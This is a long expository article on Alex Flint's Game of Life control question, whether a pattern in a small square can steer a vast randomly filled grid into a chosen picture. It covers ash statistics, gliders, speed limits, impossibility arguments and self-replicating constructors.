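# The Game of Life control question: can a small pattern steer a large random region?

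## The Game of Life, its debris and its moving parts

In May 2021 Alex Flint, an independent researcher, asked whether a designer could make a very large Game of Life grid end close to a chosen picture, such as a giant smiley face, by setting only the starting cells in one small square. Every other cell starts at random. The designer never sees those cells, and the pattern in the small square has to work for most of their possible starting states.

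Conway's Game of Life, or Life, is a cellular automaton, a grid of square cells that all update simultaneously at each step under the same local rule. The mathematician John Conway devised it, and Martin Gardner introduced it to the public in his *Scientific American* column in October 1970. Hobbyists and a few academics have studied it ever since.

### The rule

Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, four along its edges and four at its corners. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Every other cell is dead at the next step. The rule involves no chance, so the starting grid determines everything that follows. The only randomness in Flint's question is in how the starting grid is chosen.

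Three live cells in a horizontal row on an otherwise empty grid form a blinker, the most common oscillator (a pattern that repeats in place). The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. No other dead cell touches more than two, so the rest stay dead. The row has become a column, which turns back into a row at the next step in the same way. A two-by-two square, called a block, never changes because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell around it touches more than two. Hobbyists call such a pattern a still life.

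### What a random filling leaves behind

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides every cell. A cell then has four live neighbours on average, which is too many for it to be live at the next step. The chance that it is live after one step is 70 in 256, so the density drops from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent. Later densities are harder to calculate because neighbouring cells are no longer independent. *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023) describes how a burst of chaotic activity usually settles down into small patterns, which are known as ash.

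Even a tiny pattern can take thousands of steps to settle. According to the Life Lexicon, an online glossary of the hobby, the seven-cell acorn runs for 5,206 steps before it leaves 633 live cells spread over an area of 215 by 168, plus 13 escaping gliders. The best measurements for large random grids come from the physicists Cornu and Hilhorst (2018), in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*. They ran tens of thousands of random starts on grids of up to 512 by 512 cells with the edges joined. In the late stages, the surplus of live cells over the final level shrank exponentially, with a decay time of about 1,800 steps, and virtually every grid had settled by step 20,000.

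Larger grids take only slightly longer to settle. Cornu and Hilhorst argue that the typical settling time grows with the logarithm of the grid's side. For the grid Flint imagined, with 10<sup>30</sup> cells a side, their formula gives roughly 230,000 steps. This figure is only a rough indication, because it extrapolates a heuristic fitted on small grids across 27 orders of magnitude. It also assumes that nothing rare keeps some region active. The Life Lexicon warns that on an infinite grid, objects such as replicators (patterns that copy themselves) might change the long-run outcome.

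Extrapolating from their series of grids, Cornu and Hilhorst estimate that a fraction 0.02872 of the cells in ash are live, with an uncertainty of one in the last digit. An older figure of 2.8 per cent, about a fortieth too low, has circulated at least since a 2008 newsgroup post, *Ash*, in which Shintyakov gave the fraction as 0.027982, almost regardless of the starting density. He gave no grid size or error bar. Cornu and Hilhorst began their own runs with 30 per cent of cells live, but they cite simulations by others that reach the same final density from any start between about 15 and 75 per cent, including a half-filled grid.

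A typical object has four or five live cells, so that density means about one object in every square of twelve or thirteen cells a side. *Conway's game "Life" perturbed* (Vidunas and Vaicekauskas, 2025) reports that nine kinds of object make up 99 per cent of what random patterns leave: the block, the blinker, the glider, and six still lifes called the beehive, loaf, boat, tub, ship and pond.

The remaining one per cent includes a great many rare types. Catagolue, an online census that Adam P. Goucher runs, had found 542,283 distinct types of object after 319 trillion random fillings of a 16-by-16 square. A patch of ash a thousand cells on a side holds some six thousand objects, and perhaps sixty of them will not be among the common nine types. Any mechanism for clearing ash over a vast area has to handle the rare objects too.

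Ash is also much the same everywhere. Cornu and Hilhorst found that what happens at two places is correlated only over distances of about 50 cells. They compare this with an earlier experiment by Bennett and Bourzutschky, in which a boundary of cells kept randomly alive raised the density of the grid beside it, an effect that fell off over about 42 cells. Random agitation at the edge of a region therefore does little, on average, to its interior, and a pattern needs signals that keep their form as they travel if it is to influence distant cells.

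### Gliders, guns and eaters

The simplest such signal is the glider. It has five live cells, and here is one full cycle, with O for a live cell and a dot for a dead one:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.O..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..O.     O.O.     ..O.     .O..     ..O.
OOO.     .OO.     O.O.     ..OO     ...O
....     .O..     .OO.     .OO.     .OOO
```

After four steps the glider returns to its original shape, one cell further down and one cell further right. It travels because cells die at its back and come alive at its front. Patterns that travel like this are spaceships. According to the blog post *life part 14* (2020), Conway found three larger ones in 1970: the lightweight, middleweight and heavyweight spaceships, which travel along rows or columns and cover two cells every four steps. Random grids seldom produce these three. LifeWiki's *List of natural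 spaceships*, drawn from the Catagolue census of October 2022, puts the glider at 99.8 per cent of the spaceships that emerge.

A gun is a pattern that stays where it is and emits spaceships at regular intervals. Bill Gosper built the first one. In it, two copies of a shuttling pattern called the queen bee meet every 30 steps, and each meeting releases a glider. Gosper's gun was also the first known pattern whose number of live cells grows without limit. Guns of this sort are designed, and LifeWiki's *Natural* reports that, as of March 2025, no Gosper gun had ever appeared in the ash of a random filling without built-in symmetry.

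The stream is usually stopped with an eater, a still life of seven cells. When a glider strikes it at the right place, the glider is destroyed, and a corner of the eater breaks up briefly and then re-forms. According to Brown and colleagues, researchers at MIT noticed this in 1971. The eater recovers only when the glider arrives along particular lines. This ability to recover from a collision is useful for building machines, and many other stable patterns have it in the right reaction. For example, a well-placed block can destroy a beehive and come through intact.

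Most collisions change every object involved. The Life Lexicon's table lists 71 ways for two gliders to collide, not counting rotations and reflections. In 28 of them, both gliders disappear. Many of the others leave a single clean object, such as a block or a pond, and a few leave messy debris. Builders use the collisions with clean results to assemble larger patterns from gliders.

When a glider hits a block, the outcome depends on the lane along which the glider arrives. On some lanes the two annihilate each other, on others a block survives in a new position, and on others they break into a burst of activity that leaves several new objects. In Life Lexicon's *Block pusher*, three gliders together push a block one cell diagonally, and a pattern can repeat this operation to use the block's position as a memory. To use these collisions, the designer must know exactly where the block is.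 Dave Greene, an experienced builder of Life patterns, told Shintyakov that annihilation is easy enough "when you know what you're cleaning up and exactly where it is". In Flint's question, the designer doesn't know which objects are present or where they are.

### Two speed limits

A cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so no influence can spread faster than one cell per step. Hobbyists call this speed *c*, after the speed of light. Signals can approach or reach *c* if the builder has already placed a pattern to carry them. The Life Lexicon describes two kinds of wire, long stable patterns that carry a disturbance diagonally, one at two thirds of *c* and the other at five ninths. Its entry on speed boosters also mentions the telegraph, a device that carries a signal along a row at *c*, though at a low rate of information.

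The limit is lower for patterns moving into empty space. Conway proved in 1970 that no spaceship can exceed *c*/4 diagonally or *c*/2 along a row or column, as *Spaceship Speed Limits in "B3" Life-Like Cellular Automata* (2009) explains. According to LifeWiki's *Did you know/83*, for any direction of travel, a spaceship that shifts by *m* cells along one axis and *n* along the other in *x* steps must have (*m* + *n*)/*x* no greater than one half. The glider, with *m* = *n* = 1 and *x* = 4, is exactly at this limit, as are Conway's three larger spaceships.

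To see why, we label cells by coordinates (*x*, *y*) and suppose that every live cell starts with *x* + *y* at most 0.

1. A cell with *x* + *y* = 1 has just three neighbours on the occupied side, so it comes alive at the first step only if all three are live. A cell with *x* + *y* = 2 has just one such neighbour and stays dead. After one step, then, nothing is live beyond *x* + *y* = 1.
2. For a cell (*x*, *y*) with *x* + *y* = 2 to come alive at the second step, the cells (*x*−1, *y*), (*x*, *y*−1) and (*x*−1, *y*−1) must all be live after the first.
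3. The first two of these lie on the diagonal that was empty at the start, so each was born at the first step and needed its own three neighbours live. Those two sets of three overlap in (*x*−1, *y*−1). That cell was therefore live at the start with at least four live neighbours, and it died of crowding at the first step.
4. Step 2 required the same cell to be live after the first step. So the birth cannot happen.

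The front thus advances by at most one diagonal every two steps. The argument does not assume a spaceship, so the bound holds for any growth into empty space, including that of a machine that builds as it goes. Ash differs from both empty space and a wire because it has scattered objects, about one every dozen cells. These can advance a signal by a cell or two, but a glider is far more likely to hit something than to gain speed, and a machine that has to clear its path will move much more slowly than either limit allows.

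### Machines, and what one wrong cell does

Guns, eaters and collisions are enough to compute with. A glider that arrives at an expected moment stands for 1, and a missing glider stands for 0. When two streams cross, gliders that meet destroy each other, so the crossing acts as a logic gate. Hobbyists have built working computers from parts like these, and some patterns make Life simulate itself on a larger scale. In principle, a designer can run any program in the controlled region, provided that nothing disturbs it.

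That proviso is severe. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas worked out what happens when a single cell in or near each of the nine common ash objects flips between dead and live. For the blinker, 25 different flips leave something other than the original once activity has died down. The count is 28 for the block, 38 for the beehive and 52 for the pond, and it averages 32 over the glider's phases.

The block's number, 28, is easy to check by hand. If one of its own four cells dies, the gap has three live neighbours and fills again at the next step, so the block recovers. An extra live cell upsets the block if it appears in any of the 12 dead cells that touch the block, or in any of the 20 in the next ring out except the four at the corners. Four of these 28 flips turn the block into a boat and eight into a beehive. The other sixteen lead to empty space or to something outside the common nine.

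A computer built in Life contains many blocks, eaters and gliders, each in an exact position, and the gliders must also arrive at exact times. A stray live cell dies if it appears in the open space between parts, but one next to a part usually alters that part. The next glider then hits a part with the wrong shape or position, and the collision throws off debris that reaches other parts. Most such flips probably end in failure, but this is an inference from how the parts behave, and no theorem rules out a sturdier design. The random exterior is a much worse threat than single flipped cells. While it settles, it throws out gliders in every diagonal direction, and each one that crosses into the controlled region brings five live cells, on a lane the designer could not predict.

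## The question and its exact statement

### Earlier versions

In *Winning Ways for Your Mathematical Plays* (1982), Elwyn Berlekamp, John Conway and Richard Guy wrote that they thought "intelligent self-reproducing animals" would probably emerge in Life and spread through parts of the grid, given a large enough space, a random start and plenty of time. They did not say how large the space must be or prove the claim. They were describing animals that emerge without a designer and need not control anything beyond the parts of the grid they live in.

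A version closer to the control question appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The site's topic page *Cellular automata* dates it 2 June 2011 and no longer shows the author's name. The author reasoned that because Life can run any computation, a big enough random board presumably contains an AI, and asked whether that AI would eventually take over the whole board. The author first set the board at 3<sup>27</sup> (about 7.6 trillion) cells a side but, when a reader objected that this was too small, said they had meant a vastly larger number.

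In a reply to that post, a commenter asked whether any configuration has a reasonably high probability of expanding across most random fields. The commenter guessed not, unless live cells are very sparse at the start, because information about a distant danger travels no faster than the danger itself. This is nearly the control question, except that the configuration doesn't have to produce a picture.

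### The 2021 set-up

In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) has a designer choose the pattern instead of waiting for it to arise by chance. The grid is 10<sup>30</sup> cells on each side. The designer sets a square of 10<sup>20</sup> by 10<sup>20</sup> cells in the top left corner, and all other cells start in random states. The goal is for the whole grid to look as much like a giant smiley face as possible after 10<sup>60</sup> steps. The designer's square covers one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the area. Flint gives these figures as illustrations and says they may all need to be larger, since machines in Life take up a lot of room. He posed the problem to argue that a pattern able to do this would in effect be an AI.

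A glider crosses the grid from corner to corner in 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> steps, so the time limit of 10<sup>60</sup> steps allows about 2.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> crossings one after another. But the limit is also only one step for each cell of the grid. Ash has about one object in every 150 cells, so a single machine that dealt with the objects one at a time would have about 150 steps for each, including travel. That looks like far too few at the speed of a glider. A design therefore has to work in a great many places at once to meet the limit, or the limit has to be raised.

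The target covers the whole grid, so drawing the face only inside the controlled region is not enough. The writer Gwern Branwen suggested in the comments that a constructor could do this and surround the face with protective still lifes. Flint replied that he meant the goal to be defined over everything. He compared the task to building an AI in one room on Earth and having it eventually influence the arrangement of matter across the Milky Way. A perfect drawing inside the controlled region would improve the match over the whole grid by at most one part in 10<sup>20</sup>.

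The post does not specify what happens at the edges of the grid. One can treat all cells beyond them as permanently dead, or join opposite edges as Cornu and Hilhorst did in their simulations. The arguments below hold either way.

### A formal version

Let *N* = 10<sup>60</sup> be the number of cells in the grid and *M* = 10<sup>40</sup> the number in the controlled region. A setting *s* makes each of the *M* controlled cells live or dead, and a filling *r* does the same for the *N* − *M* cells of the exterior. Write *F*<sup>*T*</sup>(*s*, *r*) for the state of the whole grid after *T* steps, *g* for the target, and *d* for the fraction of the *N* cells on which two states differ. Then *s* succeeds for *g*, with tolerance *e* and reliability *p*, if

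Pr<sub>*r*</sub>[ *d*(*F*<sup>*T*</sup>(*s*, *r*), *g*) ≤ *e* ] ≥ *p*.

The probability is over the filling *r*, with a fair coin tossed for each exterior cell. Flint writes only that the cells start at random, but he measures success by the share of possible exterior configurations. This gives every configuration equal weight, which is the same as tossing a fair coin for each cell. The 2011 guess about very sparse fields therefore concerns an easier problem. With one live cell in a billion, say, a machine would spend most of its time in empty space.

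The designer fixes *s* before chance draws *r*. If *r* were drawn first, the designer could simulate the grid in advance, read off the position of every object in the ash, and prepare a glider for each one. Greene thought this case easy. In the control question, a single setting has to work for nearly all of the 2<sup>*N*−*M*</sup> fillings, and *M* cells are too few to store a list of them with the right response to each. The pattern must either gather the information it needs about the exterior as it runs, or follow a procedure that works without that information.

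For the same reason, the designer can't simply start from the finished face and compute backwards, as one commenter proposed. The computation yields a starting state for the whole grid, including the exterior, which the designer doesn't control. Flint replied that the corresponding operation in the physical universe would generally just produce an instruction to rearrange everything at once.

Success with one target would also prove little. If the target were an empty grid, a designer who did nothing would be right on 97 per cent of cells, because ash is that sparse. Many things also affect a large area without steering it, such as a supernova, which is Flint's example. He excludes such cases by requiring that the pattern be able to produce any simple shape. The formal version therefore needs a family of targets and, for each target *g*, a setting *s*<sub>*g*</sub> that succeeds for it.

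Given a family, we can define steering precisely. Take two targets *g* and *h* that differ on more than 2*e* of the cells.

1. The setting *s*<sub>*g*</sub> fails on at most a share 1 − *p* of fillings, and so does *s*<sub>*h*</sub>. Both therefore succeed on at least a share 2*p* − 1 of the same fillings.
2. On any filling where both succeed, one final state is within *e* of *g* and the other is within *e* of *h*.
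3. The two final states then differ from each other on at least *d*(*g*, *h*) − 2*e* of the whole grid.

At a reliability of 99 per cent, this holds for at least 98 per cent of fillings. In nearly every case, then, the same exterior with a different setting of one small corner would have produced a different picture everywhere.

The post gives two different figures for how reliably the pattern must work. The main text, in a passage Flint added after the first comments, requires success on at least 99 per cent of fillings. In the appendix and one of his replies, the figure is 1 per cent. Neither requirement is trivial, since a random filling left to itself has no realistic chance of settling into a smiley face. But the argument above establishes nothing at 1 per cent, because 2*p* − 1 is negative and the two settings might succeed on entirely different fillings. The 99 per cent figure also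 fits the discussion better, because Oscar Cunningham, one of the Life enthusiasts who commented, took the aim to be success with high probability, and Flint agreed.

### Exteriors that defeat any design

The question originally required success for every possible exterior, which commenters quickly showed was impossible. Richard Kennaway's proof, in a comment on Flint's post, uses an exterior that is empty except for a copy of the controlled region, rotated 180 degrees, in the far corner. The starting grid then looks the same when rotated 180 degrees. Life's rule is the same in every direction, so every later state has this symmetry too. The grid can therefore never show just a smiley face, which lacks this symmetry.

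Accepting an approximate face doesn't solve this problem. Wherever the target differs from its 180-degree rotation, a symmetric state must be wrong in one of the two opposite cells. If the target differs from its rotation on 2 per cent of the grid, every symmetric state is wrong on at least 1 per cent.

Charlie Steiner's objection is more general than Kennaway's because it needs no special symmetry. The exterior might contain a pattern just like the designer's, except that it would make a frowny face, and the two can't both succeed. Flint's appendix states the argument using two patterns, *A* and *B*, that would each produce a different final state if left to work alone. If they start in opposite corners of one grid, at least one of them must fail. The argument applies whenever the exterior contains a pattern capable of steering the grid to a different final state.

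Both cases led to the same amendment, which asks for success on most fillings rather than all of them. This easily deals with Kennaway's case, because the grid starts out symmetric only if every cell matches the one opposite it. There are *N*/2 such pairs, each with a random cell in it, so the probability is 2<sup>−*N*/2</sup>, or one in 2 to the power 5 × 10<sup>59</sup>. A full-sized rival in the far corner has probability 2<sup>−*M*</sup>, which is also negligible. But a rival might be much smaller than the controlled region, and it could be anywhere. Whether it is fair to require success on 99 per cent of fillings depends on how often small rivals appear.

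### Rivals that arise by chance

Cunningham gave a quick estimate in the comments on Flint's post. A given pattern of *n* cells, counting both live and dead cells, can sit at about *A* positions in a random field of area *A*. The cells match at each position with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so the expected number of copies is *A*/2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is at least one when *n* is at most log<sub>2</sub> *A*.

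Cunningham then used the wrong area, taking the grid to be 10<sup>60</sup> cells a side with an area of 10<sup>120</sup>. He concluded that any given pattern of up to about 398 cells should occur, or roughly anything that fits in a 20-by-20 box. The grid in Flint's post is 10<sup>30</sup> cells a side, so its area is 10<sup>60</sup> and the limit is 60 × log<sub>2</sub> 10, which is about 199 cells, or a 14-by-14 box.

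| Grid | Cells a side | Largest given pattern expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal of 2011 | 7.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 85 cells (9-by-9 box) |
| Flint's post | 10<sup>30</sup> | 199 cells (14-by-14 box) |
| Cunningham's comment | 10<sup>60</sup> | 398 cells (just under a 20-by-20 box) |

The error doesn't weaken his conclusion, since a smaller grid makes rival patterns rarer. Enlarging the grid also helps little, because squaring its area only doubles the number of cells in the largest pattern expected to occur by chance. The cut-off is sharp. On a grid with 10<sup>60</sup> cells, any particular 14-by-14 pattern should occur about ten times, while a particular 15-by-15 pattern has about one chance in 54 million of occurring.

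Nobody expects an intelligent machine to fit in a 14-by-14 box, so Flint started from the machine's size and estimated the grid. If such a machine needed a billion cells, one would expect to find it by chance only on a grid with about 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> cells. Cunningham added that it would need protection from gliders thrown out by its surroundings, and suggested a border a million cells thick with a thin scattering of blocks. That brings the area to about four trillion cells, nearly all of which must start dead, and the required grid grows accordingly. The animals in *Winning Ways* are not absurd on this reckoning, but they need a grid vastly larger than 10<sup>30</sup> cells a side.

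The estimate has two gaps. Cunningham applied it to ash, but it holds only for the starting state, because neighbouring cells are no longer independent after one step. It also counts copies of one given pattern, whereas many different patterns might serve as rivals. If one in 10<sup>60</sup> of all patterns of some size were a working rival, we would expect to find one in the starting state. Nobody has proved that the share is smaller than that, but it seems very likely, because a machine with even 1,000 cells that have to be exactly right would match only one in 10<sup>301</sup> patterns.

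A rival could in principle also assemble itself later from debris, as the animals in *Winning Ways* presumably would, but there is little time for this. If the extrapolation from Cornu and Hilhorst's simulations holds, a grid of this size settles after about 230,000 steps, and a signal can travel at most 230,000 cells in that time. So it is reasonable to treat the exterior as ash without rivals and to consider 99 per cent reliability a fair demand. This is a judgement about likelihoods, though, and the rare objects in ash may still cause trouble without being rivals in Steiner's sense.

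### Targets that no setting can reach

Other objections concern the target. Some Life states have no predecessor, so they can occur only at the start of a run. A whole-grid state with no predecessor is called a Garden of Eden, and a finite pattern is called an orphan if every whole-grid state containing it is a Garden of Eden. If the target contains an orphan, no setting can produce the target exactly.

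Orphans, which are patterns with no predecessor, can be small. *Cultivating the Garden of Eden* (2022) proves that none fits in a 7-by-7 square and adds to the known examples in squares of up to 11 by 11. By Cunningham's estimate, a particular 11-by-11 orphan would appear some 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> times in a picture chosen by coin toss on a grid of 10<sup>60</sup> cells, so almost no target of that size can be reached exactly. Salo and Törmä (2023) showed in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* that recognising orphans is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone can prove a pattern has a predecessor by producing one, but no known method efficiently confirms in every case that there is none.

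Flint's remedy was to ask for a state close to the target. This usually works, because changing a few cells removes an isolated orphan. Two results in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (Salo, 2022) show that the remedy is incomplete. One is that for every *n* there is a state with an *n*th predecessor but no (*n* + 1)st. A state can therefore have a predecessor and still be unreachable after 10<sup>60</sup> steps.

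The other result concerns a still life with a part whose only predecessor is itself. If that part is present at any step, it was present at every step before, so no collision of gliders can build it. Suppose the target is the whole grid tiled with copies of this still life, one in each box of *k* cells. If *e* is less than half of 1/*k*, any state close enough to the target must have more than half of the copies intact. Each of those copies must have had its unbuildable part in the right place from the start, which essentially never happens in a random exterior. Such a target is stable, and a very short program could print it, yet no setting succeeds at that tolerance. The family of targets should therefore specify shapes and leave the designer to choose what to make them from.

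A counting objection remains. For any one filling of the exterior, the designer has 2<sup>*M*</sup> settings, and each leads to exactly one final state. The grid has 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible states, so nearly all of them are unreachable. Flint proposed two repairs: asking for closeness again, and choosing a target with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

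The first repair helps almost not at all here. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, about 2<sup>0.08*N*</sup> states lie close enough to any given state. The reachable states and their neighbourhoods together number at most 2<sup>0.08*N* + *M*</sup>, a vanishing fraction of 2<sup>*N*</sup>. To cover all 2<sup>*N*</sup> states, the tolerance would have to be within a ten-billionth of one half. A tolerance that large would be useless, because a grid filled at random agrees with any given state on about half its cells.

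With the limit on complexity, a counting argument no longer rules out success, though it gives no reason to expect it either. Fewer than 2<sup>*L*</sup> pictures have programs shorter than *L* bits, so if *L* is well below 10<sup>40</sup>, there are more than enough settings for every such picture, with room left in the region for machinery. A smiley face needs far fewer than 10<sup>40</sup> bits. A stricter count, over fillings of the exterior, applies to reversible rules but not to Life, which is not reversible.

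### How close is close enough

The question becomes trivial if the tolerance *e* is too large. Suppose that the face lights 1 per cent of the grid and the rest should be dark. In ash, 2.872 per cent of cells are live, regardless of where the picture falls. Untouched ash is therefore wrong on 97.1 per cent of the cells that should be lit and 2.9 per cent of those that should be dark, which comes to 3.8 per cent of the whole grid. A designer who is allowed a 5 per cent error can succeed by leaving the controlled region empty.

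A smaller tolerance still allows odd results, since a machine that cleared the entire grid and drew nothing would score 99 per cent. Comparing this with a machine that does draw the face requires knowing how the lit areas could be filled. A solid block of live cells won't work, because each interior cell has eight live neighbours and dies at the next step. Elkies (1997), in *The still-Life density problem and its generalizations*, proved that no still life covering the plane can have more than half its cells live. His proof assigns each live cell the part of the plane nearest to it, then shows that these parts must average at least two cells in area if no live cell has more than three live neighbours. Alternating rows of live and dead cells reach the limit of one half.

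Lit areas therefore need a texture. One of Elkies's examples is a lattice of blocks that repeats every three cells in both directions, which makes four cells in every nine live. It has the convenience that a finite patch is stable without a special border. Here is how the candidates compare, cell by cell, with a target that is solid in the lit areas:

| Final state of the grid | Cells that agree with the target |
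|---|---|
| Untouched ash | 96.2% |
| Face made of blocks, ash left in the dark areas | 96.6% |
| Empty grid | 99.0% |
| Face made of blocks, dark areas cleared | 99.4% |

The second row shows that counting cells one by one is a poor measure of resemblance when the picture is mostly dark. Anyone looking at that grid from far enough away would see a smiley face, because the lit areas are about fifteen times as dense as the ash around them. Yet it scores barely better than doing nothing and worse than a blank grid.

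A better measure judges the lit and dark areas separately and requires a small error in each, so that a blank grid fails. Another divides the grid into tiles, perhaps a thousand cells a side, and compares the density of live cells in each tile with the brightness of the picture there. This second measure is little affected by texture and small blemishes, and it suits Flint's wording, since he asked that the grid resemble a face. An even simpler remedy would be to choose a picture that lights about half of the grid, because untouched ash would then match it on only about half of the cells.

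The choice of measure determines how much of the grid the machine has to clear. It must clear nearly all of it if leftover ash counts as an error, but can leave 99 per cent as it is if ash is allowed. Either way, it needs a method of clearing ash, because it must get through ash to reach the lit areas and remove what is there before it builds. Requiring the picture to last is also sensible. The formal statement covers only step *T*, and Elkies's limit doesn't apply to a pattern that is still changing, so a designer might try to arrange for a brighter face that exists for a single step. A face made of blocks doesn't change once it is finished, as long as nothing hits it. If the machine needs more room to work, it can place the blocks five cells apart, and the lit areas will still be more than five times as dense as ash.

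## What has been built in empty space

Gwern Branwen's suggestion that a constructor could draw the face assumes that the constructor has room to work. It does if every cell of the exterior starts dead. A glider then travels undisturbed until it reaches something the designer put there, and the designer can simulate every collision beforehand. Hobbyists have worked on this easier case since 1970, and most of what they know about building in Life comes from it.

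### Building with gliders

Construction can start with two gliders. Six of the 71 possible collisions leave a block, one leaves a beehive and one leaves an eater, according to LifeWiki's *Glider synthesis*. Further gliders can then hit the block to move it or turn it into something else. If no direct collision yields the object they want, builders first place several still lifes as bait, then send a final glider to trigger the reaction that produces it.

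Gliders that arrive from several directions usually have to be timed to the exact step. A slow salvo avoids this, because its gliders all travel the same way and each reaction settles before the next glider arrives. *New Wrinkles in the Slow-Salvo Construction Game* (2014), a survey of the technique, explains that the delay between two gliders can be as long as the builder likes, with one restriction. If a target is a blinker or similar oscillator, the delay can change only by an even number of steps, so that the glider hits it in the right phase. An early example, from Nick Gotts's work in 1997, used 53 gliders to build a switch engine that lays an endless trail of blocks. A switch engine is a small pattern that moves eight cells diagonally every 96 steps.

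A slow salvo can build anything that gliders can build at all. *New Wrinkles* still listed a closely related claim as a conjecture with a proof "within easy reach", but LifeWiki now gives the result as established. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* outlines the argument:

1. Start with any recipe for the object, however many directions its gliders come from and however exact their timing.
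2. For each of those gliders, design a small group of still lifes that releases it when struck. Link the groups so that one incoming glider sets them all off at the right moments. Builders call the whole arrangement a seed.
3. Build the seed with a slow salvo, one still life at a time, and then send the glider that triggers it.

### Construction arms and self-copying machines

A slow salvo needs gliders on many lanes, but a gun fires along only one. Builders solve this with a construction arm. A stationary circuit fires gliders along a fixed lane at a block called the elbow. Some combinations of gliders push the elbow further out, some pull it back, and some make it release a glider at right angles. The elbow's position determines which lane the released glider takes, so a program of pushes, pulls and firings can produce whatever salvo the builder needs.

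The available moves can be crude. In one set that Adam Goucher found by automated search in 2020, a pull moves the elbow three cells diagonally and a push moves it four. One push and one pull move it out by one cell, and three pulls and two pushes bring it back by one, so it can reach every position. Simon Ekström showed in December 2015 that a single stream of gliders on one lane, at least 90 steps apart, is enough to run a universal arm. Placing a block on the output lane can therefore turn almost any circuit that emits gliders into a constructor.

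An arm that takes its program from a tape is a universal constructor. Conway proved in 1970 that Life allows one, but only an outline of his proof ever appeared, in *Winning Ways* in 1982. Paul Chapman built a prototype in 2004 that read its instructions from stationary objects and produced a single eater. With a small change, it produced an endless line of eaters. The prototype could in theory have copied its own machinery, but it could not copy the tape.

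In May 2010 Andrew Wade published Gemini, which LifeWiki's *Universal constructor* describes as the first spaceship that moves by building a copy of itself. It rebuilds everything except its tape. Gemini moves an average of 2,560 cells along one axis and 512 along the other every 16,849,793 steps, and the known method of building it that uses the fewest gliders takes 173,449. Dave Greene followed in 2013 with the first pattern that replicates itself. LifeWiki suggests calling it a propagator because its copies form a line.

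Later machines were much smaller. The Demonoid, a spaceship that rebuilds itself along a diagonal, needed 48 still lifes for its machinery, including the parts that destroy each old copy. By December 2015 there was a recipe for one with 12,016 gliders. A version from June 2017 had 19 still lifes for each construction arm.

Goucher's 0E0P metacell, one of the largest structures assembled in Life, imitates a single cell of some other grid rule. A dead metacell is empty space, so its neighbours have to build the entire structure, instructions included, whenever a new cell is born. With a suitable rule, copies fill an area that grows with the square of the time. *New Wrinkles* reports that Golly, the simulator most hobbyists use, could not run the metacell through a full cycle in a reasonable time.

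These parts look sufficient to draw Flint's face in an empty exterior, though nobody has assembled them into a machine that does it. If the lit part of the face covers 1 per cent of the grid, with blocks three cells apart, it needs about 10<sup>57</sup> blocks. A single constructor would have about 900 steps to place each block, which is tight when one arm needs 90 steps between gliders. A replicator that spreads in two dimensions would avoid this problem, because each copy would place only the blocks in its own neighbourhood. Each copy would need about 200 bits to record its position, plus the short program for the picture. The copies would have 10<sup>60</sup> steps to spread across 10<sup>30</sup> cells, or 10<sup>30</sup> steps per cell. So the answer in empty space is very probably yes, but this is an engineering judgement and has not been proved.

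### Any buildable pattern from fifteen gliders

In November 2022, hobbyists completed a design by which 15 gliders, alone on an infinite grid, can build any pattern that any number of gliders can build, and leave nothing else behind. However complicated the pattern is, only the gliders' starting positions change, so the distances between them must encode the instructions for building it.

The idea came from a hoax in 2015, when a forum member claimed to have decoded a secret signal about a vast spaceship that 386 gliders could build. Goucher noticed that the number was quite plausible, because if 385 gliders could build a universal constructor, the distance to the last glider could encode the entire blueprint. *Fixed Cost Glider Construction, Part II* (2018) summarises the first design of this kind, which used 329 gliders. Later designs used 59, 35 and then 32, and in September 2020 Daniel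 Vargas, a newcomer to the forum, reduced the count to 17. None of these designs came with a full recipe for building a chosen object and clearing up afterwards.

The machine measures the distance to an approaching object by bouncing a signal off it. Suppose a switch engine is *D* cells away diagonally and heading towards the base. The switch engine moves a twelfth of a cell per step, and a glider moves a quarter.

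1. A glider leaves the base. The gap closes at a third of a cell per step, so the two meet after 3*D* steps, at a distance of 3*D*/4 from the base.
2. The returning signal takes another 3*D* steps to cover that distance.
3. In those 6*D* steps the engine has advanced by *D*/2, so the distance is now half what it was.

Each round trip halves the distance again. If the machine can tell whether the distance, in suitable units, is odd or even, it can record a 1 for odd or a 0 for even and round down before the next trip. Starting from 13 units, it records 1 and leaves 6, then records 0 and leaves 3, then records 1 and leaves 1, and finally records 1. These are the binary digits of 13, read from right to left.

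Vargas found an efficient way to do this with switch engines that fire a stream of gliders ahead of them. A signal can meet the oncoming engine at either of two moments in its cycle, 192 steps apart. In one case a glider comes back, and in the other a glider is missing from the stream. The two outcomes also handle the rounding. The design needs four such engines. One encodes the recipe by its distance, another supplies the signals, and two more at right angles to them turn the digits into commands for a construction arm.

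Each engine takes four gliders to build, and one more glider makes the arm's first target, for a total of 17 gliders. A hobbyist known as dani found a way to build one pair of engines with seven gliders instead of eight. She and Pavel Grankovskiy then saved another glider by making the target with a stray glider from one of the engines.

Grankovskiy had by then assembled the complete recipe. His test object was Alan Hensel's decimal counter, a 1994 pattern that displays a running count in digits. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* breaks the recipe down as follows:

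| Stage | Bits |
|---|---|
| Build a better construction arm and hand control to it | 1,274,729 |
| Build a second constructor that works from stored data | 192,584 |
| Clear the debris | 133,900 |
| Build the decimal counter as a seed | 58,173 |
| Remove the constructor and trigger the seed | 8,020 |

(These figures add up to about 1,600 more than the post's total of 1,665,791.) The better arm takes up three quarters of the recipe, but it reads the digits in groups of nine and does far more with each of them. The machine has to store the instructions for the last three stages because no more signals come back once the approaching engine crashes into the rest.

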